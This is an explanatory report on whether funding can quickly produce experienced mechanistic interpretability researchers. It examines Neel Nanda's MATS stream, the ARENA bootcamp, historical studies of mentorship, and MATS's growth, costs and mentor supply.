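# Can funding create experienced interpretability researchers quickly?

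## What an experienced interpretability researcher can do, and how long it takes to learn

Mechanistic interpretability, or interpretability for short, is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. The field exists because developers have little idea why their language models work. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a model predicts text well, without anyone writing down the rules it follows.

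Chris Olah, now a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". It first appeared publicly in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers in 2020 and 2021, according to *Mechanistic?* (2024), a paper on how the word's use has changed. The early aim was to reverse engineer a network, much as a programmer reconstructs readable code from a compiled program. Many researchers now use the term for almost any inspection of a model's internals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, describes two broad approaches. Researchers can take the network apart and work out what each component does, or start from a concept the network might use and look for the components that match it. Much of the interest comes from AI safety. Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000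 Hours that he wants the field to examine models that behave worryingly and tell people whether to be concerned.

Funding can provide stipends, computing power and places on training programmes almost at once. Whether it can also produce experienced researchers, and how fast, depends on what they know that a clever newcomer does not.

### A small experiment

Nanda sets beginners an exercise in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), a guide he last updated that September. The learner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, then feeds them to GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model tiny by current standards. Each layer of the model passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. The learner records these at a middle layer and subtracts one average from the other:

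*v* = (average activations on happy prompts) − (average activations on sad prompts)

The result, *v*, is a steering vector. While the model replies to another prompt, the learner changes the activations *h* at that layer to *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. A second model rates how happy the replies sound. If the ratings rise, the model seems to represent something like happiness as a direction in its activations.

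Activation steering is only a few years old. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) took the difference between a model's activations on a single pair of prompts, such as one for love and one for hate. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averaged this difference over hundreds of pairs, which tends to cancel out the quirks of any one prompt.

A newcomer can get this running quickly, but deciding whether to believe the result is harder. Adding any vector of the same length might change the replies, so *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses random vectors of matched length as controls. Nanda's guide describes a published method for making a model unlearn things, supposedly using a meaningful steering vector. Later work found that a random vector did just as well, provided it was large enough to break the model. To be worth using,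 a new method must also beat a baseline, meaning a simpler existing method. Here the baseline is asking the model to be cheerful.

Such traps are common. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that popular interpretability methods, including some causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title comes from a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics similarly found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

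In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did a professional version of the beginner's exercise. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across emotions. A beginner does the same subtraction. Most of the remaining work went into ruling out less interesting explanations. They removed directions that also varied in emotionally neutral text. They kept a prompt's wording almost fixed, changing only the dose of a painkiller someone had taken, to see whether the vectors responded to the meaning or only to the words. They also steered the model as it chose between pairs of activities. Adding the "blissful" vector to an activity raised its rating by an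 average of 212 points, on a scale like the one used in chess, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

### Skills sorted by how fast feedback arrives

Nanda's guide splits a project into four phases. In ideation, the researcher picks a problem. In exploration, which often takes more than half the project, they gather information without yet having a firm hypothesis. In understanding, they test a specific hypothesis, and in distillation, they turn the findings into a few claims that outsiders can check. The skills needed for these phases differ in how soon a learner finds out whether a decision was right.

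| Feedback arrives within | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result |
| Days | Grasping the field's main ideas; exploring without getting stuck; writing up |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to drop a line of work; spotting a bad idea without spending a project on it |
| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

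The rows overlap somewhat. Anyone can read a plot within minutes of making it, but Nanda counts noticing that a convincing plot is an illusion among the skills that are slow to learn.

His advice is to learn the quick skills first and rely on others for the slow ones, by extending a published paper or taking an idea from a mentor. The guide sets out three stages. The first takes at most a month of full-time work, roughly 200 hours, and covers the basics: coding a small language model from scratch, learning the core techniques, and skimming the literature. The second is two to four weeks of throwaway projects, each lasting one to five days. The third has no fixed end. The learner works in sprints of one or two weeks and drops the project after each sprint unless it is going very well, in which case it grows into a full project. On this timetable a full-time learner begins serious work after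 about two months, though these figures are one supervisor's advice, not measurements of how fast people progress.

### Research taste

At that point, the learner still lacks mainly what researchers call taste. *Research Taste Exercises* (Olah, 2021) defines it roughly as the ability to choose good problems. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds the choice of what to read and which methods to try. The definition in *My research process* (Nanda, 2025) is broader still and covers every project decision without an obvious right answer, such as which odd result to pursue or which experiment would settle a question.

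Some evidence supports the broader definition. Zhong and colleagues compared more than 90,000 research proposals from AI agents with what human research communities later did. The agents picked up a community's topics and methods well enough but rarely arrived at the concrete approaches its members pursued, which suggests that picking a promising area is easier than finding a specific approach.

Nanda breaks research taste into three main parts. Intuition is the quick feeling that a result is promising, or too neat to be true. The conceptual framework is explicit knowledge of how language models work and what each technique can and cannot reveal. The strategic picture is a sense of which problems matter, what others have tried and what would count as new. People can learn much of the framework and the strategic picture from papers and conversation, but they need cases to learn from to develop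 intuition. Nanda also includes conviction, which helps researchers get through setbacks, but warns that people usually acquire it well before their intuitions are good enough to justify it.

Taste is slow to learn because researchers have few cases to learn from. Olah points out that testing an idea properly often takes months, so a researcher gets feedback on their taste only a few times a year. Someone who runs five experiments a day sees over a thousand results in a year, while someone who needs three months to learn whether a project was worth doing sees about four. Those four are also noisy, since a good idea can fail through bad luck or poor execution.

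Using taste takes very little time, though. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in a second interview, recorded in July 2025, that he meets each pair of his trainees for an hour and a half a week and often never reads their code. The trainees can do the coding, which takes up most of a project's hours. He needs only minutes to advise them on which experiment to run next, but they would struggle to replace that advice.

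MATS, a large AI safety fellowship based mainly in Berkeley and London, now tests applicants for research taste. Its *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* analyses a 2026 round in which 393 applicants judged a hypothetical research direction. In pairs of one applicant whom mentors later ranked for a place and one whom they did not, the ranked applicant had the higher test score about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A composite score for research and technical skills did about as well, at 62%, but the two scores were almost uncorrelated, so the taste test does seem to measure something separate. However, the test is easy to game, since the 24 applicants flagged for misusing AI tools averaged the same score as the top group. Mentors' rankings are also only guesses about who will do good research.

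Experienced judgement is also quite fallible. According to *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), even experts need substantial experience to predict which of two ideas will perform better. In the same paper, a system trained on 6,000 past pairs of ideas beat human experts in language processing by a wide margin, though it got just 64.4% right. On this narrow task, choosing between two given ideas scored on benchmarks, records of past results could replace some of the experience.

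### What a mentor does

A mentor can supply the skills that take a trainee a long time to learn. In Nanda's account, the mentor first provides a project idea, which lets the trainee skip the hardest step. The mentor then helps the trainee decide what to do next and pushes them to give up on a direction that isn't working, which Nanda considers one of the most valuable things he does. A mentor also looks for flaws in the results that someone deep in the project no longer sees, and knows the literature well enough to say which baselines readers will ask about and what others have already done. Finally, the mentor provides a reference. Employers discount praise from strangers, so a recommendation from a researcher they know can get a trainee hired.

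Mentors can also help trainees learn taste faster. Olah suggests that a trainee write down a list of research ideas, have a mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the disagreements. The ratings are worse evidence than doing the projects, but they take about an hour instead of years. Nanda tells trainees to predict his answer before they ask a question and to find out why when they guess wrong.

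Some researchers doubt that imitating mentors is the way to learn. Olah's note quotes Christian Szegedy, who felt that most of his errors came from listening to mentors he respected. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and failed are seldom asked for advice. Nanda concedes that many mentors have poor research taste. Doubling the number of mentors in a programme therefore may not double the amount of good advice.

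### Three levels of experience

A *contributor* can carry out a project under guidance. They have the skills whose practice gives feedback within minutes or days, and rely on others for the rest. An *independent researcher* can choose and finish projects alone, which requires taste. A *supervisor* can also direct other people's research.

The last step, supervising other researchers, takes more than better research taste. Nanda regards managing researchers as a very different skill from doing research, and thinks famous professors are often the worst supervisors because they have no time. Good supervisors have limited time too. The forum post *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* notes that each senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality suffers. But less experienced researchers can do some of the mentoring. Nanda advises newcomers to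 seek out people who joined his team in the past six months, because they have free hours and already know enough to help a beginner.

His own career shows how quickly someone can become senior in the field. By mid-2025 he was leading DeepMind's team after about four years in the field, with no degree beyond a bachelor's. He attributes this mostly to luck. He said that in a tiny, fast-growing field, a person can become one of the most experienced for reasons that have little to do with ability. Seniority in interpretability is therefore weak evidence of ability.

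### Two expectations

People can learn the basics of interpretability quickly, which supports optimism about funding. Nanda calls the field unusually easy to learn alone, with plenty of tutorials, short feedback loops and modest computing needs. AI tools have made it easier. He found one intake of his trainees strikingly better than the intake six months earlier, and gives better coding assistants much of the credit. Some complete newcomers in his programme have published at top conferences within months. He recruits for that programme and admits he is biased about the field, but anyone can use the tutorials and small models.

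The opposite view is that judgement cannot be hurried. If a researcher gets only a few verdicts a year, a larger stipend will not bring more of them. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, adds that AI is rapidly taking over the execution of research, leaving the choice of what to study as the bottleneck, and concludes that funders should stop paying for implementation capacity. On this view, if a surge of funding mainly trained contributors, it would buy the kind of labour that is getting cheaper. Africa did not expect AI to replace judgement within 18 months of March 2026, and the poor performance of the agents that Zhong and colleagues tested in November 2026 fits that forecast so far.

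These positions conflict less than they seem to. The evidence for speed is mostly about contributors, while the argument for slowness is about the two higher levels, and Nanda himself holds both positions. People still disagree about how much contributors can achieve when few people are able to direct them, and whether good mentoring can help researchers become independent sooner. Any attempt to create researchers through funding should therefore be judged by the level they reach and how soon they reach it. Counting their papers doesn't show their level, because a trainee's paper may rest on the mentor's idea. A sound project on a problem the researcher chose alone is better evidence of independence, and the later work of a researcher's trainees is better evidence of the ability to supervise.

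## One supervisor's training programme: Neel Nanda's interpretability stream

Nanda trains newcomers in a stream of the MATS fellowship. A stream is the group that works under one mentor or mentoring team. According to MATS, he had worked with about 60 fellows there by 2026. Because Nanda, an experienced researcher, supplies most of the judgement, we can roughly estimate how many of his hours go into each paper and see what a funder could buy more of.

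### From application to paper

To apply, people choose an interpretability problem, research it for about 12 hours (20 at most) and send Nanda a write-up, with up to two more hours for a summary. They may study for as long as they like beforehand, and he urges them to use language models, since they would do so in the job. Ideally, he learns something new from the application, and the applicant states a hypothesis about a model, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains the result clearly. Nanda says he wants the most promising people, whatever their credentials, and past fellows range from undergraduates to professors.

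About 32 applicants enter the exploration phase, a paid online programme that lasts five weeks. For the first three weeks they prepare part-time however they like, by reading, going to talks or trying projects of a few days with one another. They then spend two weeks full-time on a research sprint in pairs. Nanda warns that they mostly have to teach themselves, because he is one person and there are more than 30 of them.

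Nanda picks about eight people for the research phase, based largely on their sprint projects. They work in person for 12 weeks, again in pairs, and each pair writes a paper. He meets each pair for an hour and a half a week and answers some messages in between. Many fellows then take an optional extension of 3 to 12 months to finish the paper, and some write a second one.

Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, gave the same phases and numbers for summer 2026. Applications were due on December 23, with the online phase in February and early March and the research phase from June 1 to August 21. Someone who applied at the deadline would finish the research phase eight months later, having done about 14 weeks of full-time research. Much of the remaining time is waiting, including 12 weeks between the two phases. A funder could shorten those gaps, but even without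 any, the programme would take 17 weeks, or nearly four months.

### Eighteen hours per pair

Nanda's meetings during the research phase add up as follows:

4 pairs × 1.5 hours × 12 weeks = 72 hours

That is 18 hours per pair. MATS expects fellows to work 40 hours a week, so the eight of them work 3,840 hours in total, and Nanda spends about one hour in meetings for every 53 hours they work. His total time is higher, because this leaves out messages, reading drafts, and judging applications and sprint projects. Applicants do much of the work of selection themselves, spending about 1,200 hours on every hundred applications.

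More funding could expand almost every part of the programme except Nanda's supervision time. For its winter 2027 programme, MATS offers fellows $6,400 a month, plus up to $16,000 a month of computing power in technical streams, and pays for housing, meals and travel. Over 12 weeks, each fellow would receive about $18,000 in stipend and at most $44,000 in computing power. Eight fellows would therefore cost up to half a million dollars before housing, meals and travel. Ten times the money would pay for 80 fellows, but meeting them in pairs would take Nanda 60 hours a week on top of his job running a research team.

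The programme can get a little more training out of each hour of Nanda's time. The exploration phase lets 32 people learn mainly from the work and from each other. In MATS's eighth cohort, in 2025, five people who got no further than that phase found other MATS mentors as a result. MATS also employs research managers, who meet most fellows every week to help them plan and solve problems. This takes some work off mentors, and MATS can presumably hire research managers more easily than it can find another mentor like Nanda.

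The supply of mentors grows when former fellows start to mentor fellows themselves. Arthur Conmy, who came through Nanda's stream and now leads a team under him at Google DeepMind, also has a MATS stream. He interviews people from the sprint whom Nanda doesn't get to work with. Conmy told applicants that he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch to execute quickly, so his stream adds places mainly for people who already have the practical skills.

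### What level the fellows reach

In August 2025 Nanda reported that he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 papers through MATS. He also reported 15 papers at top conferences. Seven alumni were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two led research teams at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

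The papers are good evidence that fellows become contributors. If all 50 fellows worked in pairs, their 30 papers come to a little over one per pair, and Nanda says that all his recent fellows have published their papers at a top machine-learning conference. But Nanda guided every pair, so the papers don't show what the fellows would have achieved without him.

The seven company jobs are somewhat stronger evidence. Companies have their own reasons to hire people who will soon need less guidance, and they have seen more of a candidate than one paper. Still, a manager on a large team may choose a junior researcher's problems for years, so someone with a job at a leading company could be at either of the lower two levels.

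The only evidence that anyone has become a supervisor is that three of the 50 (6%) lead teams. They are Conmy and the two at the AI Security Institute. One of those two is Joseph Bloom, whom Nanda mentored in MATS's fifth cohort and who, according to MATS, is now the institute's head of model transparency. The share who lead teams may well rise, since many of the 50 finished recently. But Conmy had already written several good interpretability papers when he became a fellow, so the stream did not turn a beginner into a supervisor in his case, although he says, plausibly, that Nanda still added a fair amount.

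The result that best supports optimism about speed comes from the eighth cohort, in which five of the eight fellows had almost no earlier experience of interpretability. Nanda thought they were doing extremely well by the middle of the programme. This is strong evidence that an able newcomer can become a contributor in a few months, but it provides little evidence about the two higher levels, which nobody could have observed by then.

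### How much of this is selection

Nanda chooses his final eight after watching candidates do research for two weeks. People who do well in such a trial would probably write decent papers under many mentors, and some might do so alone. The five newcomers show that he doesn't pick only trained interpretability researchers, but they may already have been excellent programmers or scientists in some other field.

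For summer 2026, MATS scored applicants on their written materials and let roughly the best 600 apply to individual streams. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* covers 23 of Nanda's trainees who were also in that pool. Fourteen had scored too low to go through in the normal way. Even so, 13 of the 23 (57%) were ranked by at least one stream as someone it might take, compared with 19% of the finalists for empirical research. The 14 low scorers did just as well as the other nine.

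One explanation is that Nanda's research task finds good people whom a screen of written applications misses. Another is that his training had made his trainees better, or at least better known, by the time the streams chose. The numbers are too small to tell which explanation is right, and some of the rankings may be Nanda's own, which would make the comparison partly circular.

Written applications are a poor guide to how fellows will perform. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares what MATS knew at admission with how mentors later rated the fellows in three earlier cohorts of 55 to 67 people each. The application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in those ratings. Much of the rest could come from the project, the mentor, noise in the ratings, or abilities that only show up in actual work, which is what Nanda selects on. Because mentors rated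 only people MATS had admitted, the figures understate how much admission matters overall.

A fair test would follow both people who narrowly got into the final eight and people who narrowly missed it. The closest example is from the eighth cohort, when Nanda helped eight to ten people who had not got into the research phase to write papers based on their sprint projects. Able people can apparently get to a first paper with much less support than a full place provides.

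Selection probably explains most of how fast fellows learn to run experiments. It explains less well why their projects turn out to be worth doing. Someone a few months into the field has had little chance to develop research taste, so the taste behind these projects more likely comes from Nanda.

Some of the career benefit has little to do with research ability. Of the 123 alumni who answered a 2025 MATS survey, 32 said the programme improved their skills, but 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The survey was voluntary, and successful alumni are more likely to answer. A CV line and a reference can get someone hired without making them better at research, and both would help less if many more people had them.

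### Teaching the basics in a bootcamp

Teaching the basics takes far less of an expert's time. ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a London bootcamp that teaches the practical skills of AI safety research in four or five weeks, depending on whether participants need the introductory week on neural networks. Only one week covers interpretability. Participants work through written exercises in pairs, build a small transformer (the type of network behind language models), reproduce results from well-known papers, and ask a teaching assistant for help when they get stuck. They spend the last week on a short project of their own and career advice.

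ARENA ran the course twice in the first half of 2026 and surveyed everyone at the start and the end.

| | ARENA 7.0 | ARENA 8.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | January–February 2026 | May–June 2026 |
| Applicants | About 370 | 571 |
| Participants at the end | 29 | 26 |
| Average self-rating in interpretability, out of 10 | 3.7 before, 7.0 after | 3.7 before, 6.4 after |
| Estimated self-study needed to match the interpretability week | 3.2 weeks | 2.4 weeks |
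| In a hiring process for AI safety work on the last day | 4 | 6 |
| Of these, processes that arose from attending | 1 | 2 |

Participants estimate that the course makes them learn about two or three times as fast, though one thought the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do the work at all. Similarly, the median trainee in Nanda's stream rates the exploration phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time.

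ARENA wrote that the interpretability week had turned beginners in the January intake into competent practitioners who could contribute to research, alone or with others. That is a lot to conclude from how people rate themselves after a week of exercises. In the later course, some participants reported getting only about halfway through that week's material. A more cautious reading is that the bootcamp prepares people to begin a project like those in Nanda's sprint, which makes them nearly contributors in the terms used here.

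The job figures are also weak evidence that the summer course led to jobs, because all six people who finished it with a full-time job in AI safety lined up had their offers before it began. A survey on the last day found only two hiring processes that arose from attending, though it would have missed any that took longer. ARENA selects heavily too. Only about one applicant in 20 completed the summer course, 12 of the 26 had or were working towards a doctorate, and eight had already done some work in AI safety.

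A fair guess is that ARENA costs between £9,000 and £15,000 per participant. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant of £817,200, then about $1 million, but not how many courses it covered. If it paid for two, the 29 people above and the 27 who took ARENA in autumn 2025, each place cost about £14,600. If it paid for three courses of that size, each place cost a little under £10,000. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) records a smaller grant of £245,895, which would come to about £8,800 per person for a single course of 28. The estimate could be well off if ARENA had other income or spent part of the money on something else, such as writing new material.

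A bootcamp like this is much easier to expand than Nanda's stream. An expert writes an exercise once and any number of people can use it, and a teaching assistant has to know the material but doesn't need to be able to judge whether a research idea is good. Many of the complaints in summer 2026 were about a crowded office, bedrooms without air conditioning in a heatwave and rushed lectures, most of which money can fix.

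### Do good mentors cause success?

Successful researchers often had distinguished mentors, but distinguished mentors also get to choose the most promising students. If this selection fully explained the pattern, the shortage of people like Nanda would matter less, and a funder could find talented trainees and assign them to any available mentors. Two large studies try to separate the effect of mentoring from the effect of selection.

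Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used the Nazi dismissal of professors as a natural experiment. In April 1933 the government passed a law that expelled Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. German universities lost 18% of their mathematics professors within two years. Göttingen lost 10 of 17 and Berlin 5 of 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody. That 18% accounted for 47% of the profession's citation-weighted output. Most emigrated at once and could not keep supervising from abroad. Their posts often stayed empty for years, partly because the states didn't want to pay a successor's salary on top of a dismissed professor's pension.

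The dismissals changed the quality of a student's department for reasons unrelated to the student's talent. Waldinger collected the records of all 690 people who received a doctorate in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938, and estimated an equation of roughly this form:

*student's outcome* = *b* × (average quality of the department's professors) + *c* × (students per professor) + (lasting differences between departments) + (differences between years) + (other factors)

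He measured a professor's quality by later citations of the articles they published in top journals from 1925 to 1932. Talented students prefer good departments, which could inflate *b*, the number of interest. He therefore predicted each department's quality and student numbers per professor from the dismissals, then used only the predicted values. In effect, he asked whether students did worse after 1933 where the dismissals had lowered quality, compared with students elsewhere in the same years.

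They did, by a wide margin. The table shows the effect of raising a department's quality by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much departments differ.

| Outcome | Average for all students | Effect of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Work ever cited in mathematics journals | 30% | +16 percentage points |
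| Lifetime citations | 11 | +6.3 |

Students may have suffered from the upheaval itself. The design partly addresses this, because several departments lost professors who were weaker than their colleagues, which raised average quality. A bigger limitation here is that Waldinger measured whole departments. Better professors may have helped through their advice, lectures, contacts or influential references, and departmental averages can't separate these effects. But Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) reports that the careers of students whose own supervisors were highly cited suffered most, which suggests that supervisors themselves mattered. These students also spent about three years on a dissertation, with far more supervision than 12 weeks with Nanda provides.

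Good colleagues seem to matter most early on. In *Peer Effects in Science*, a companion paper on the same dismissals, Waldinger found that department quality made no difference to established professors' output, which depended more on their co-authors, whether or not they worked in the same department. If interpretability is similar, experienced researchers are more useful working near beginners than near each other.

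*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) covers far more people but has a weaker design. It traces 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics from 1960 to 2017. The researchers put mentors into groups of six who were similar on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and university rank, but only one of whom later won a scientific prize. Students who graduated before the prize could not have been drawn by it. If mentors with equal reputations attract equally good students, any later difference between those students should come from something the future prizewinner taught them.

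In the raw data, the future prizewinners' students were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize and 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. After the researchers controlled for factors such as the students' citations and co-authors, the ratios fell to 2.1 and 1.4. These adjusted figures are odds ratios (the regression coefficient for winning a prize is 0.732, and *e*^0.732 ≈ 2.1), which are close to ratios of probabilities when events are rare.

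The study's weak point is its assumption that the two sets of students started out equal. Some students may have noticed that one mentor had better ideas well before any prize committee did, and students who can tell already have good taste. Prizes also depend on who nominates whom, so a prizewinning mentor might help a former student win one without having taught them anything. The two sets of students did get similar first jobs, which is some reassurance that they started out similar. Waldinger's study is better evidence that teaching has an effect, but this one more directly addresses what an individual mentor passes on.

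Two of its findings matter to funders of short programmes. For about the first ten years after graduating, the students of future prizewinners had weaker records than the comparison group, with 28 citations a year against 37, and only later pulled ahead. A funder who ranked mentors by their trainees' early papers would have backed the wrong ones. Students also did best when they moved to topics their mentor didn't study and wrote only a small share of their papers with that mentor. A first paper on a problem from Nanda's list may be a sensible start, but judging by these careers, a fellow who keeps writing such papers misses much of the benefit of having a mentor.

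A second mentor may also help. In a study of 18,856 biomedical researchers, *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) found that postdoctoral mentors were more strongly associated with later success than doctoral supervisors. This is a correlation, and good researchers can choose better second mentors, but it fits the idea that people become independent some time after their first training.

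The evidence conflicts on how many trainees a good mentor can take. Ma and colleagues found that mentors with more students had less successful ones, and attributed this to divided attention. According to Times Higher Education, Waldinger concluded from German mathematics that doctoral students do well in large groups. They could both be right, since students who get less of a mentor's attention in a large group can still learn from one another, as they do in Nanda's exploration phase. Nanda has been cautious about committing his own time. He had eight fellows in MATS's eighth cohort and planned for about eight in each of the next two.

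## MATS from 2022 to 2026: what happened to quality as the programme grew

If a funder cannot buy more of Nanda's time, it can pay for more mentors instead, as MATS has done since late 2021. MATS covers most kinds of AI safety research, including interpretability, governance and security, and its cohorts have grown from about five people to 120. If fellows in the large cohorts did as well as those in the small ones, money can probably expand mentored training well beyond one unusually good supervisor.

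### From five people to 120

The pilot took only people nominated from an online AI safety course. Ryan Kidd, a participant who is now MATS's co-executive director, described the pilot in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. The table shows what followed.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2021–22 | about 5 | – | by nomination |
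| 2022 | 30 | 5 | – |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 23 | 429 |
| Summer 2024 | 95 | – | 1,220 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | – |
| Summer 2025 | 106 | – | – |
| Winter 2025–26 | 93 | – | – |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | about 2,200 |

The 2022 figures come from a MATS fundraising appeal, and the latest numbers of fellows and mentors come from MATS's *Summer 2026*. For summer 2024, summer 2025 and winter 2025–26, the table counts only the fellows whom mentors later rated, so those cohorts may have been slightly larger.

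Kidd said in the interview that MATS had doubled every year. He may have meant its staff or budget, because cohorts took two and a half years to grow from 63 fellows to 120. MATS also now runs three cohorts a year, having held its first autumn cohort from late September to early December 2026. By August that year, it had trained more than 630 people.

MATS became harder to get into as it grew. It accepted 15% of applicants in winter 2023–24 and made offers to about 5% in summer 2026 (120 ÷ 2,200). The lower rate doesn't prove that fellows got better, since applying also became easier. In 2023 most mentors set applicants demanding questions or tasks, and MATS accepted that this would put some good people off. By January 2026 it had shortened the first application to an hour or two (MATS, 2026).

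The number of mentors grew faster than the number of fellows. MATS had six fellows per mentor in 2022, 2.7 in winter 2023–24, 2.0 a year later and 1.2 in summer 2026. Many of the 100 mentors probably do only a little, so fellows may not get as much extra attention as the ratios imply. In one large stream, researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and the safety nonprofit Redwood Research pool their projects. Each project has one primary mentor, and co-mentors come to meetings when they can help. In winter 2023–24 the median fellow reported two hours of contact with their mentor a week. MATS now tells applicants to expect at least one hour a week.

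### What a fellow costs

MATS told donors that one more fellow would cost $22,400 in winter 2023–24 and $24,400 in summer 2024. Kidd put the cost at $35,000 for summer 2025 and $40,800 for 2026.

More generous terms explain part of the rise. MATS fellows received $40 an hour in summer 2023. After asking alumni what they would have accepted, MATS cut this to $30 for the following winter, which freed enough money for about 18 more places. The alumni's average answer was $2,160 a month, less than half of the new rate, and 35% would have come unpaid. The survey missed anyone the stipend had deterred, but for most fellows pay evidently wasn't the obstacle. For summer 2027 MATS offers $19,200 for 12 weeks, which is $40 an hour again, plus $24,000 of computing. Those two items alone come to more than $40,800.

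One extra fellow costs less than the average fellow, because MATS already has its staff and offices. Grants for particular cohorts give a rough idea of the average. Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, supported the summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 cohorts together. It gave MATS $3,382,029, in two payments that appear in MATS's *Financial Transparency*. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) records another $2,381,609 for AI Safety Support, an organisation that had been paying fellows' stipends. The two cohorts had about 172 fellows:

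($3,382,029 + $2,381,609) ÷ 172 ≈ $33,500

Open Philanthropy also lists $2,321,550 for research in the winter cohort, or about $30,000 for each of its 77 fellows. That brings Open Philanthropy's total funding to roughly $64,000 per winter fellow, not counting other donors.

Dividing all donations by all fellows gives a similar answer. MATS received $6.2 million in cash in 2024 and $20.9 million in 2025, which makes $29.5 million with the grants to AI Safety Support. If all of this went on the four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2025–26, the average is

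$29.5 million ÷ 371 ≈ $80,000

If the money also covered the 120 fellows of summer 2026, the average falls to $60,000. The actual average could be outside this range, because donations don't match cohorts exactly.

That price covers more than the initial 12 weeks. According to MATS, about 75% of fellows continue into an extension of 6 to 12 months, and extensions make up roughly 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme. The average fellow therefore gets about 30 weeks (12 ÷ 0.4), at $9,000 to $12,000 a month.

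Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants, provided 96% of MATS's 2025 funding, so one funder largely decides how fast MATS grows. An extra $100 million would pay for 1,250 fellows at $80,000 each. They would need more than 1,000 mentors at the summer 2026 ratio of fellows to mentors.

### Where the mentors come from

MATS's executives used to choose mentors based on how much a person's research might reduce catastrophic risk from AI and what trusted experts thought of it. For winter 2024–25 they handed much of this judgement to 12 advisors, including Nanda. MATS calls the arrangement a "chain of trust", in which advisors choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their projects. At least three advisors rated nearly every mentor applicant from 1 to 10. MATS took those who averaged 7 or more, plus some between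 5 and 7 to keep a spread of research areas.

That winter, 87 people applied to mentor and MATS accepted 38. The applicants had asked for 223 fellows in total, nearly three times the 80 places MATS had planned. For the following summer, 115 people applied to mentor.

The programme therefore isn't limited by a shortage of volunteers. MATS has described mentor time as its main constraint, yet in winter 2023–24 it could not afford as many fellows as its existing mentors wanted. More money would have let it add some fellows immediately. To grow further, it would have had to accept mentors whom its advisors rated lower. Outsiders can't tell how much worse those mentors would have been, because the ratings are confidential.

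MATS accepted only 7 of 24 prospective interpretability mentors, compared with half of those in other fields. It had already decided to reduce interpretability's share of the programme, so some of the 17 it turned down may have been good mentors. A funder who wanted more interpretability researchers could probably have found mentors for them at the time.

Extra mentoring takes time from research. In a survey of the winter 2023–24 mentors, 95% said another fellow would slow their own projects, and 20% said it would leave less time for their other fellows. MATS's research managers offset a little of this loss. The median mentor credited them with four extra productive hours over ten weeks.

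A training programme can loosen this limit if enough of its alumni become mentors. Some MATS alumni have, including Conmy from Nanda's stream. MATS lists Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, as both an alumnus and a mentor. Jesse Hoogland, who runs the research organisation Timaeus, was mentoring by winter 2023–24, at most about two years after he took part in MATS. MATS doesn't seem to publish a count of alumni mentors, so any estimate of how often alumni become mentors is a guess.

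According to Kidd, about 10% of alumni from before 2025 had founded a safety organisation or team. Using that as a rough guide, suppose that one fellow in ten eventually becomes a mentor. A mentor with 1.2 fellows in each of three cohorts trains 3.6 a year, so producing one new mentor takes nearly three years, plus the time the new mentor needs to gain experience. If that is about right, alumni can sustain steady growth over several years, but they can't supply ten times as many mentors within a year. The true rate could be higher, since people can mentor without founding anything, or lower, since a founder may have no time to mentor.

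Hiring people who are already experienced would be quicker. In August 2026 MATS opened applications for a residency that will support up to 30 researchers a year for 6 to 24 months, with the first starting in early 2027. It is partly for professors and senior researchers from neighbouring fields, who already know how to do research but would need to learn the subject. Some could presumably mentor quite soon.

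### Steady ratings from changing mentors

Mentors' ratings of their fellows are the most direct evidence on quality. MATS (2026) reports that the average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in all four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2025–26. The share of fellows rated as high quality stayed between about 25% and 35%.

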